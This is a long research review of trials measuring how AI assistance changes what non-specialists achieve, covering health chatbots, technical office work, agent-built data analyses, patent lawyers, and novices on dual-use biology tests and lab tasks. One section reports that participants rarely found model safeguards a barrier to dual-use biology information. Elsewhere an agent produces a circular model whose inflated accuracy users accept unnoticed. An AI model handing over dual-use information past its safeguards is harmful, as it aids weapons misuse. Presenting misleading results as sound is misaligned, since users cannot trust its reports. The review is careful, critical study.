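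An answer counted as accurate if one of the system's top five diagnoses matched what a clinician had told the user. Only 1,228 users reported such a diagnosis, so the figures provide little evidence about complaints that cleared up without a visit. Breda and colleagues also report that the system's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, though the doctors could not ask their own questions. The study had no group without AI. In the Oxford trial's terms, it measured whether the model mentioned the right condition, but not whether the user acted on it.

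People seem willing to answer the extra questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with two systems in random order. Participants rated a version trained to ask for context as more helpful and better tailored than ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one of two structured assistants to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Users of the structured assistants more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Neither experiment checked whether participants made better medical decisions, and feeling prepared is weak evidence that they did.

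### Newer models tested without laypeople

Tests of the models alone suggest that they are still weak at gathering information as of late 2026. *Hx2Dx* (2026) had models interview a patient and then make a diagnosis. It also had the other models make diagnoses from the conversations of the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, with its own diagnoses removed. Every other model did better with these conversations than with its own. But even GLM 5.3 Flash had failed to draw out some of the evidence, and the other models still scored 10 to 28 percentage points lower than when they had the full written case. GPT-6 Luna, the model that free ChatGPT users get, had the largest gap, scoring 83.9% with the full case and 56.3% with the conversations.

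In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested how three models first reply to short, misspelled messages from invented patients (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). In 9 of 12 cases, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One patient was vomiting and suspected food poisoning, but also had diabetes and had skipped insulin, a potentially fatal combination. None of the models asked this patient about long-term illness or regular medicines. A short instruction to ask questions first cut the 9 cases to zero, but still only one model asked the diabetic patient about illness or medicines in its first reply. The test used only four scripts, so it demonstrates the problem more than it measures how often it occurs.

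The best-known test of 2026 also had no human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the test did not reflect normal use, in which people answer follow-up questions (Advisory Board, 2026).

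The 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases, which produced 64 responses across their variations. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the basic version of each case. When the models had to pick one of four letters under the original exam-style rules, they underestimated the urgency of the four emergencies 17% of the time. The figure was 50% when they answered a patient-style message in ordinary prose, and 21% when they had to answer the same message with a letter.

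Much of this difference came from converting prose answers into scores. The scale had one option for going to the emergency department now and another for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Every prose answer that counted as too mild had recommended same-day care, which fits neither option well. Also, 60% of the prose answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient was to check or report back. Such advice works only if the patient does the check and understands the result, and the test included no patients, so it didn't measure whether they would.

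## People doing work they were not trained for

Members of the public in the Oxford trial judged medical symptoms no better with a chatbot than without one. AI has helped people more with technical and office work. Researchers have given engineers' tasks to trainees and coding tasks to management consultants, and in both cases those with AI did clearly better than those without it. It is less certain whether they understood their work, would have noticed a serious mistake in it, or could have repeated it without AI.

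*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involved work outside the user's occupation.

### Apprentices attempting engineers' tasks

About 60% of German workers hold an apprenticeship qualification. Apprenticeship curricula and exams are the same nationwide, so researchers can tell which tasks lie beyond an apprentice's training. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues used this uniformity to test 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve vocational schools. Some were learning to develop applications, and the others to set up and connect computer systems.

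Within each school, the researchers randomly gave some apprentices a ChatGPT Pro account. The rest worked without AI or the internet, as they would in their exams. Every apprentice first did a baseline task without AI. Each then attempted one task from the curriculum and two harder ones beyond it, which required the skills of an early-career software or network engineer.

On those two tasks, apprentices with ChatGPT scored 26 to 31 percentage points higher. On the curriculum task, they gained about 44 points. Overall, AI roughly doubled scores. If a gain of about 30 points doubles a score, the score rises from about 30% to about 60%, so the apprentices could do much more of an engineer's task but still fell well short of full marks.

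Part of the gain came from AI raising the share of apprentices who submitted a substantive answer. This increase was largest on the tasks where the control group scored lowest. Even a mediocre answer raises the average, because a missing one scores zero. Among apprentices who submitted an answer, those with AI also scored higher.

An apprentice at work could look up documentation or ask a colleague, so the uplift there is probably smaller than 26 to 31 points.

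Immediately after each task, Brosch and colleagues had the apprentices answer four questions about the material without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT did no worse, and for several tasks they did better, although other researchers had found that unrestricted AI use could harm learning. The questions didn't test what the apprentices remembered a month later. Some of the ChatGPT users' advantage may also have come from having just seen a worked answer, which the apprentices who gave up had not.

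Apprentices who rated their own AI skills above the median generally gained more. The difference came mainly from skill in using AI effectively rather than from knowing how it works. Earlier schooling made no systematic difference. This suggests that the ability to get good results from AI is partly separate from general education, though people don't always judge their own skills accurately.

### Consultants doing data science

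*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes a spring 2024 trial with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), most of whom had little or no coding experience. The trial used GPT-4, then ChatGPT's latest model. The researchers designed tasks that ChatGPT would get wrong by itself, to try to stop participants from pasting in a task and submitting whatever came back.

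The researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants. Of these, 573 began the experiment, and the main results cover the 487 who submitted work for both of their tasks. About equal shares of the two groups dropped out, so the losses probably did little to bias the comparison, but the consultants who remained may have been more motivated than the firm's average consultant.

Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. In the coding task, they wrote Python code to clean two files of customer and product data and find the top five customers. In the statistics task, they looked for faults in an AI-written plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage, and interpreted the results of predictive models. In the prediction task, they built a model from data on past international football matches and worked out how predictable each match was.

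The control group could use the internet and had about 20 minutes' training in finding technical answers with Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The AI group had the same amount of training in using ChatGPT for technical problems. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI. The table shows how far each group's average fell below the data scientists' average. Its details come from an earlier version of the paper, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues' *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*.

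| Task | Points below data scientists, without ChatGPT | Points below data scientists, with ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 |

These gains are more informative than the apprentices' because the control group had good alternatives to AI. Wiles and colleagues nevertheless found that consultants with ChatGPT did not do as well as the data scientists. Consultants who could already code came closest, finishing about 5 points behind on both coding and statistics. They gained about as much from ChatGPT as the other consultants but started from a higher level.

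The coding score also overstates how close the consultants came to finishing. It measures the share of ten steps that a participant got right, but the final answer, a list of five customers, was correct only if all ten steps were. Among those who submitted the coding task, 5 of the 167 consultants with ChatGPT got every step right, and none of the 133 without it did. ChatGPT brought most of the consultants who used it much closer to the right list, but nearly all of them still got it wrong.

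The training and the nature of the task may both help explain why ChatGPT helped consultants with code when chatbots had not helped the public with symptoms. Code that doesn't work often produces an error message, which the user can paste back into the chat. People deciding whether a headache is an emergency get no such signal. This difference would also explain why the gain was so much larger for coding than for the other two tasks, though the trial did not test it.

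Several of the paper's authors worked for BCG and one for OpenAI, so both employers had an interest in the outcome. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models could probably do much more of the same work by themselves. That would raise the consultants' average, but it would not necessarily make them better at judging whether the answer was right.

### Handing the whole task to an agent

Agents can do most of a data analysis while the user is away. Ma and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use one and asked them to think aloud. The participants were five each of data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers. The researchers divided them into 8 experts and 12 novices by their self-reported experience and confidence in data science.

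Participants had 30 minutes to work with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running as an agent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task came from the hiring process for data scientists at a major software company, where candidates had several days. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave and submit it with their results and a recommendation. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to invent a reasonable substitute and be careful about what they concluded from it.

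When the agent received the instructions in a single request, it typically made a circular error. For example, it might label everyone who works more than 50 hours a week and attends few meetings as a leaver, then train a model to predict leavers from those same two variables. The model scores above 90% accuracy because it only has to reproduce the agent's own rule, but it has learned nothing about who actually resigns.

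Of the fifteen participants who got as far as building a model, eleven submitted work containing this error, and none of the eleven noticed it. Some rows in the table cover fewer people because not everyone got far enough to be assessed.

| Result | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Produced fully working code with example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
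| Could explain what information the model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Submitted a model with the circular error | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

The researchers also rated how much each participant left to the agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the task but understood less of the result. Two designers submitted everything the instructions required, yet could not explain how their model worked and had not realised that the data had no record of leavers. One expert data scientist answered every question about the work correctly but completed only an eighth of it.

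Ma and colleagues also conclude, on thinner evidence, that people who delegated more were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The nine participants who began by pasting the instructions into the agent averaged 51% for validity, while the five who began by exploring the data averaged 65%. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance, and the researchers treat their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

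Experts did not always use their expertise, and knowing data science was of little use to those who never examined the analysis. Four of the eight experts steered the agent closely and reviewed its output critically, but another divided the work among several agents and ran out of time before looking at the result. Three experts scored zero for understanding.

The short session probably exaggerates the disadvantage of being careful. A data scientist who spends half an hour exploring the data may have a complete and valid model by the end of the day, while a novice who already has a complete-looking document has less reason to keep working. But plenty of office work has a tight deadline, and then the person who delegates is the one with something to hand in. Everyone in the study had the agent, so the results can't show whether any of them would have done better without it.

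### Checking work one could not have done

The circular error was hard to catch partly because it made the results look good. A novice sees 95% accuracy as a success, but an experienced data scientist knows that resignations are hard to predict and may wonder what went wrong. People who could have done a task themselves know roughly what a plausible answer looks like, and an implausible one often prompts them to check.

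The novices did try to check the agent's work. Two designers read it closely, though one admitted that she "cannot really pick out issues", and both scored 38% for validity, below the novice average. Two other participants had the AI review its own work, and both of their submissions were complete but contained the circular error. One of them had asked whether the prototype included everything on the list of requirements. That was a check for completeness, and to ask whether the accuracy figure was meaningful, he would have needed some idea of how it could mislead.

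Participants who had trusted AI more at the start were more confident in what they had produced at the end, but their work was neither more complete nor more valid. Seven of the twelve novices had described themselves as more hands-on than the researchers later judged them to be. They were describing their usual work, so some may have been accurate about tasks they knew better.

In a separate exercise, all 20 participants looked for flaws in a plan and an analysis without using AI. About 70% objected that the analysis had left out people who didn't use the software it was meant to evaluate. Nobody noticed that another passage described a negative relationship when the numbers showed practically none. The first flaw was visible in the text, but finding the second required comparing a sentence with the figures behind it. Experts missed it too, so novices and agents are not the only ones who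 have difficulty checking work.

Using a model doesn't necessarily teach people where it fails. After the BCG trial, Wiles and colleagues asked the consultants how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. On each of the four problems it could not solve, those who had just used ChatGPT rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did. One of these problems was splitting a bill between people who had ordered different things. ChatGPT had just helped the consultants with work they could not do themselves, which may have made splitting a bill seem easy for it.

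People who misjudge a model's limits can miss the right answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a different experiment at BCG, with 758 consultants, which found that AI improved work on some tasks and made it worse on others that seemed about equally difficult. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes the task that the researchers chose to be beyond the AI. Nothing in the task indicated that consultants should rely on their own judgment, and those with AI reached the correct solution less often than those without it.

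A specialist could review the work, and Wiles and colleagues suggest including someone on the team who understands data science. This helps only if reviewing takes much less time than doing the job from scratch. One data scientist in the agent study said he found it hard to go back over an analysis that AI had built, whereas in his own work he would have known immediately where to look. If many untrained colleagues produce analyses that only he can check, the time they save is offset by the time he spends checking.

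### Software built by people who cannot program

People can also describe a program to an agent in ordinary language and receive working software, a practice known as *vibe coding*. Ma and colleagues give the example of a product manager who builds an interactive prototype instead of relying on an engineer. The 16.8% figure for work outside people's own occupations covers all unfamiliar tasks, so it doesn't show how many of these people build software.

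The coding task at BCG came close to a controlled test of non-programmers. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics, and ChatGPT made them far better at it. But they had detailed guidance on how to clean the data and only had to turn it into Python. Someone building an app also has to decide what it should do, including what should happen when a user enters invalid data or two people change the same record.

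In the agent study, designers did more open-ended work, and their experiences differed widely. One sent the agent only two messages in the session and received a complete prototype that he could not explain. Another spent the session asking about the method, had almost nothing built by the end, and later could not recall much of what the agent had told him. Half an hour was enough time for a non-specialist to get a prototype, but apparently not to learn how it worked.

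People who can't read code can still test what software does, but their tests can miss security flaws. Suppose a volunteer at a sports club asks an agent to build a membership website. If the sign-up button does nothing, the volunteer will notice and ask for a repair. But if the site lets any visitor see members' addresses and medical notes, every page may still appear to work, and the volunteer may learn of the problem only when a member complains.

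Neither study examined code for security flaws, so we can't infer from them how often software made this way is unsafe. The risk depends on what the software is used for. A program that sorts one person's recipes can fail without hurting anyone, but the club's website holds information about people who had no part in building it. Agents can also look for security flaws (a later section covers their use in computer intrusions), but the volunteer would have to think to ask, then judge whether the repair had worked.

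### Whether skill remains when the tool is removed

The claim that AI makes people more skilled can mean that they achieve more while using it or that they become better at the work itself. The trials above support the first meaning. Testing the second requires having people work without the AI.

The BCG trial ended with five technical questions, on topics such as probability and handling missing data, which both groups answered without ChatGPT. Participants who had used ChatGPT for the earlier tasks did no better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that strengthens people only while they have it on.

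Learning would have been hard to detect in this test. The consultants had spent at most three hours on the tasks, under time pressure, and five questions can detect only fairly large differences in knowledge. The control group had also practised, using Google and Stack Overflow. The result therefore suggests that ChatGPT taught people no more than those resources did, but both groups may have learned something.

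Tsipursky describes an experiment in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 high-school students a chatbot while they practised mathematics. An ordinary chatbot that could supply answers raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% worse than those who had never had a chatbot. Other students used a chatbot tutor designed to make them work through the problem, which raised their practice scores by 127%. Their exam results were not significantly different from the control group's.

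The customer-support agents in another study that Tsipursky describes did seem to learn. At one company, 5,172 agents received an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations, and they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. They kept some of this improvement when the assistant was temporarily unavailable. Tsipursky tentatively suggests that the agents learned because they edited the suggestions, saw how customers reacted and could apply the lesson to the next case. A student who copied an answer skipped that practice.

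In a randomised experiment by Reyes, university students with AI access learned more, and the gains were still there a week later. Students who used AI to explain concepts improved most in their later unaided writing, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. If the students chose their own approach, some of this difference may arise because keener students ask for more explanations and also learn more from them.

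### Patent lawyers after three months

These experiments mostly covered short periods or school exercises. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 practising patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Ninety lawyers, chosen at random, received a writing assistant that Google was developing, and the other 43 kept their usual legal tools without generative AI. David Autor is an economist at MIT, and his six co-authors work for Google.

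After about ten days, and again after about three months, the lawyers drafted part of a patent application for an invented product. Attorneys at an independent firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that AI access raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations the first time and 0.38 the second. The first gain is equivalent to moving up about ten places in a ranking of 100 drafts from the control group. *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this first gain came mainly from a reduction in weak drafts. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience appeared to gain more than senior lawyers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

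At the end of the three months, the lawyers also corrected an AI-generated patent draft that contained many errors. This time nobody was allowed to use AI. The exercise tests the judgment people need to review AI's work, such as noticing that calling a part "essential" could needlessly narrow what the patent protects.

Senior lawyers who had spent three months with the assistant outperformed senior lawyers who had not by 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but fewer of them received middling scores and more did either well or poorly. Autor told Fortune that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people who already understood the work improved their underlying skills (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*).

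The sample behind this contrast is very small. 박 (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, notes that only 24 junior lawyers completed the correction task, 7 of them in the control group. With groups of 17 and 7, a simple calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction. Allowing for differences between firms might narrow this somewhat. Even so, the result is consistent with the juniors gaining as much as the seniors did or losing a good deal of skill.

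Another possible explanation for the seniors' advantage is that they had learned the typical flaws in AI drafts. Three months of correcting an AI assistant's drafts would prepare them well to correct another one, but less well to correct a human colleague's draft. That skill would still be valuable in an office that uses AI, but it is narrower than better legal judgment.

Google's involvement also calls for some caution, because it supplied the assistant, paid the direct costs and regularly hires the participating firms. However, the results were not wholly flattering to the company, and the independent grading protects against the most obvious bias. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the trial's public registration, allowed for up to 350 participants, but only 133 joined and 91 of them completed every task. Dropout rates were similar in the two groups.

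Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* raises the longer-term concern that today's gains from AI depend on judgment people developed before they had it. If beginners no longer do the work that builds this judgment, there may eventually be too few people able to check what AI produces. The lawyers' results fit this concern but are weak evidence for it. Lawyers take years to become senior, and the experiment can't compare the groups for that long because the control group could use the assistant after three months.

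## Novices answering specialist biology questions

Frontier models now outscore specialists on many biology tests. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) evaluated 27 models on eight of these tests and found that OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on a test of practical virology. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, but a model's high score doesn't guarantee that it will help its users much, as the Oxford trial showed. In trials on biological risk, Anthropic has compared people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

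*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices with AI against novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks, done on a computer rather than in a laboratory. The novices with AI did much better, and on some tests they also did better than experts.

### Participants, models and tasks

The study had 57 participants in two groups. Ten people, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions over two months for $28 an hour. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person's results with AI could be compared with their own results without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They earned $50 an hour, and most did a single long task, which they were randomly assigned to do with or without AI.

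Participants in the AI condition had access to several models at once, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. People working without AI could search the web with AI summaries turned off.

| Test | Subject | Questions or tasks | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
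| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in virology | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Practical biology research | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge | 20 | 6 hours |
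| ABC-Bench | Programming tasks in biology | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | One design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Six of the eight tests therefore depend on the same ten people. Some participants had tested language models before, so they were probably better than most novices at getting useful answers from them. People with a little laboratory experience could qualify as novices, and one participant mentioned drawing on theirs.

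In the first three tests in the table, each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer counts as right only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random on a question with five statements would be right about 3% of the time.

### What the figure of 4.16 means

Zhang and colleagues summarise their overall result by writing that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and it overstates how much more often they were right. The paper puts accuracy without AI at about 5%, which is enough to work out the difference:

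1. At 5% accuracy, there are 5 right answers for every 95 wrong ones, so the odds of a right answer are 5 ÷ 95, or 0.053.
2. Multiplying by the odds ratio gives the odds with AI: 0.053 × 4.16 = 0.219.
3. Dividing those odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a chance: 0.219 ÷ 1.219 = 0.18, or 18%.
4. Going from 5% to 18% multiplies the chance of a right answer by 3.6.

The paper gives the accuracy with AI as just over 17%, which would make the last figure about 3.4. The difference is probably due to rounding, and "roughly three and a half times" fits both. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. If accuracy without AI was exactly 5%, the same calculation gives an accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%, or 2.4 to 5.3 times as high.

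Even with AI, novices answered incorrectly more than four times out of five. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, objects that a large multiplier hides this low competence. However, the strict marking makes every score look low, including those of experts. The researchers also gave credit for nearly correct answers by counting how many changes each answer would need to become correct. By this measure, novices with AI came closer than novices without it on all three strictly marked tests.

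### Large gains, and one test without any

Novices with AI scored higher on seven of the eight tests. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the average rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, almost four times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it rose from 5.1%, not much better than guessing, to 27.7%, which is more than five times as high but a smaller gain in percentage points.

The widest gap was on one of the ABC-Bench programming tasks, where people with AI averaged 77.8% and people without it averaged 16.7%. Only about 15 people attempted this task, so the true gap could be quite different. On another programming task, everyone in both groups scored zero.

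Long-Form Virology was the exception. Participants without AI averaged 58.2% and those with it 53.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help because everyone had two hours to study the published paper that explains the method behind the task. Participants had to interpret a source instead of finding one. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by withholding the paper from some participants. If it is right, a good document can sometimes replace a model, though a novice outside a study would have to know which document to look for.

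The researchers also accidentally left some of the task's instructions out of the version they gave to people, so they marked its final part on seven criteria instead of ten. This affected both groups of participants equally, but it makes their scores hard to compare with those of models working alone.

### Novices, experts and models alone

Four of the tests had scores from experts who used the internet but not AI, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The table shows two of those three and the one on which the experts did better. Its last column comes from an April 2026 trial of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that created several of the tests and helped run the study.

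| Test | Experts without AI | Novices with AI | 2025 models alone | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.2% | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3) | 52.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 64.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.5% | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | 56.2% |

The comparison with experts favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. With as much time, the experts might have kept their lead on more of the tests, and with AI they might have done better still. The columns also don't always cover the same questions. For example, the novices answered 60 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, while the models answered all 322.

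Models working alone usually did better than the novices who used them. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% on the Virology Capabilities Test without a human user. Novices in the study used this model most, but they averaged 27.7%, apparently scoring about ten points lower than if they had pasted every question into Gemini and copied its answers.

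Part of the loss probably came from novices overruling correct answers. Zhang and colleagues had an AI system label participants' notes about their work. By its labels, 83.1% of participants with AI tried to verify what a model told them, and 51.9% expressed doubt about which of several models to believe. One participant got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini on a practical point and had to do outside research to settle it. An expert might have known which was right. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but this is only a correlation, and deferring is a good strategy only where the model is usually more accurate than the user.

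The way novices asked also mattered. Some had a model explain the topic or describe a procedure, then compared the possible answers with the explanation themselves. That gives a novice more chances to make a mistake than asking for the answer directly. One participant complained that a model had looked for the best-fitting answers when the question required every correct one. Under strict marking, one missing statement makes an otherwise correct answer wrong. The researchers avoided this problem in their own tests by instructing the models to identify all the correct statements.

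In the Oxford trial, people often left out symptoms the chatbot needed. For the biology questions, the novices had the whole problem in writing and could copy it, which may be one reason they gained so much more.

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 27.8%, ahead of both the average model (10.7%) and the best one (21.1%). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. The evidence for that is thin, because with 18 questions and one participant listed for each, 27.8% corresponds to five right answers and the best model's score to about four. A few participants also found questions from this test posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

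### When the help stops

Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best guess and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100. The researchers wanted to see when AI helps most, when it stops helping and whether it ever makes answers worse.

On most tests, including World Class Biology and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, people with AI kept improving as they worked, while people without it hardly improved even with extra hours of searching. Scale AI, which led the study, reports that the advantage from AI often grew with time. A trial that gave people only half an hour could therefore have found a much smaller effect.

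The records don't show a common point at which participants stopped benefiting from the help. Participants could stop once they felt they had made no real progress since their last guess, so the later records come only from those who kept going. More hours might not have helped the people who had already stopped.

Long-Form Virology was again different, with the scores of people using AI falling slightly over time. But its six parts were separate problems done in order, so the falling scores may only mean that the later parts were harder. People with AI did better than people without it on the fourth part, but worse on the second, third and fifth.

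Novices were also bad at recognising when they had finished. When participants said they were 100% confident, their answers averaged about 45% accuracy with AI and about 35% without it. AI therefore made confidence a somewhat better guide to accuracy, but novices who felt certain were still wrong more often than right, and their certainty gave them no reason to ask another question.

### Getting information despite safeguards

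Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce this use of the models in realistic situations.

The AI system that labelled participants' notes found no complaint about safeguards in 89.6% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it appears that safeguards rarely got in the way, because nobody asked participants about this directly and people don't always write down every obstacle. The percentages from this part of the study also fit a total of 77 cases, although only 57 people took part, so the labelling probably counted people once for each test they took. The system also applied the label "LLM refusal" to 22% of the cases without AI, where no model could have refused anything, so some of its labels may be unreliable.

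*Novice Uplift?* argues that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger safeguards, which would explain the lack of complaints. That is probably true of many of the questions, but not all. When the researchers gave Long-Form Virology directly to four models, two refused most or all of it, and models also refused some questions on other tests. The study shows that safeguards rarely bothered people answering these questions, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would affect someone who openly asks for help with a weapon.

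Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, which users can easily recognise. They did not compare the two, and wrong answers would mislead researchers with legitimate questions.

### Knowing the answer and doing the work

The main objection to the study is that answering questions about biology is different from doing laboratory work. That work depends on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI on their core laboratory tasks, as the next section describes.

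The experts' scores support the objection. Virologists who scored 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test can run experiments, but few people would expect the same of a novice who scored 28% with AI. The test evidently leaves out much of what makes the virologists competent.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their study covered only digital tasks, and they call the step to laboratory work an urgent open question. They argue that specialised expertise has been one of the most important barriers to biological weapons, and that AI lowers this barrier even if others remain. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, similarly concludes from the two trials that the intellectual barriers are falling faster than the physical ones. It adds that neither trial tested novices who plan the work with AI and have trained staff or machines carry it out.

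Donoughe and Cai, who co-wrote the study, also question how much tacit knowledge matters. Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* says that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how far they agree with each other and how hard their knowledge is to write down. It bases this on SecureBio's research but gives no figures. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* says that SecureBio has confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written instructions work.

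These replies are more convincing about planning than about manual work. If experts can write down more of their knowledge than they think, models can learn it and pass it on. But a beginner may still fail with written instructions that work for a trained scientist or a machine, because the beginner has to carry them out by hand and notice when something has gone wrong.

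## Novices carrying out laboratory work

In the study of specialist biology questions, novices with AI gave about three and a half times as many correct answers as novices with only the internet. Trials in real laboratories have found much smaller benefits. Most of this evidence comes from the randomised trial described earlier, which Hong and colleagues ran at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what frontier AI can do in synthetic biology.

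### Eight weeks at the bench

The 153 participants had 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory in the summer of 2025. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had frontier models with safety classifiers switched off.

The trial had five kinds of task. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus were the core tasks, because together they model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring genetic material. The virus in the trial was harmless and cannot reproduce by itself.

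Participants received safety training but no lessons in laboratory work. Each task had a goal but no procedure, so they had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included some they didn't need. They could repeat a task as often as they liked and work on several at once. Unlike a determined person outside the trial, they could not message anyone for help or study the subject at home.

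| Kind of task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

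The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). If AI made no difference, the AI group would still come out at least this far ahead by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The test looked only for a benefit, and a test that also allowed for harm would roughly double that figure. Hong and colleagues also compared the groups on three other tasks, and four independent comparisons would produce at least one result this strong by chance about a fifth of the time.

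AI probably did help people grow cells, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success rates widened to 79.7% with AI against 62.5% without, which is statistically significant at the 5% level. This analysis leaves out people who quit, but it excluded similar numbers from each group, 13 with AI and 12 without, and two of those excluded from each group had succeeded.

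### What so few successes can rule out

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the main result could easily have gone the other way. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its completion rate to 7.8%, putting it ahead.

If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the confidence interval implies a rate with AI between about 1.6% and 17%. This rules out the gain of more than 20 percentage points that Hong and colleagues had planned for, at least for people like these, with these models and this much time. That gain would have slightly more than doubled the success rate they expected without AI. A doubling is still consistent with the data, because it would raise the rate from 6.6% to only about 13%. Even if AI had tripled the odds of success, taking the rate to about 17.5%, the trial would have missed the effect about one time in four.

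Of the 77 people who had AI, 73 failed to finish, so AI was not enough for most of them, regardless of how the control group did. The result doesn't show that AI was useless, however.

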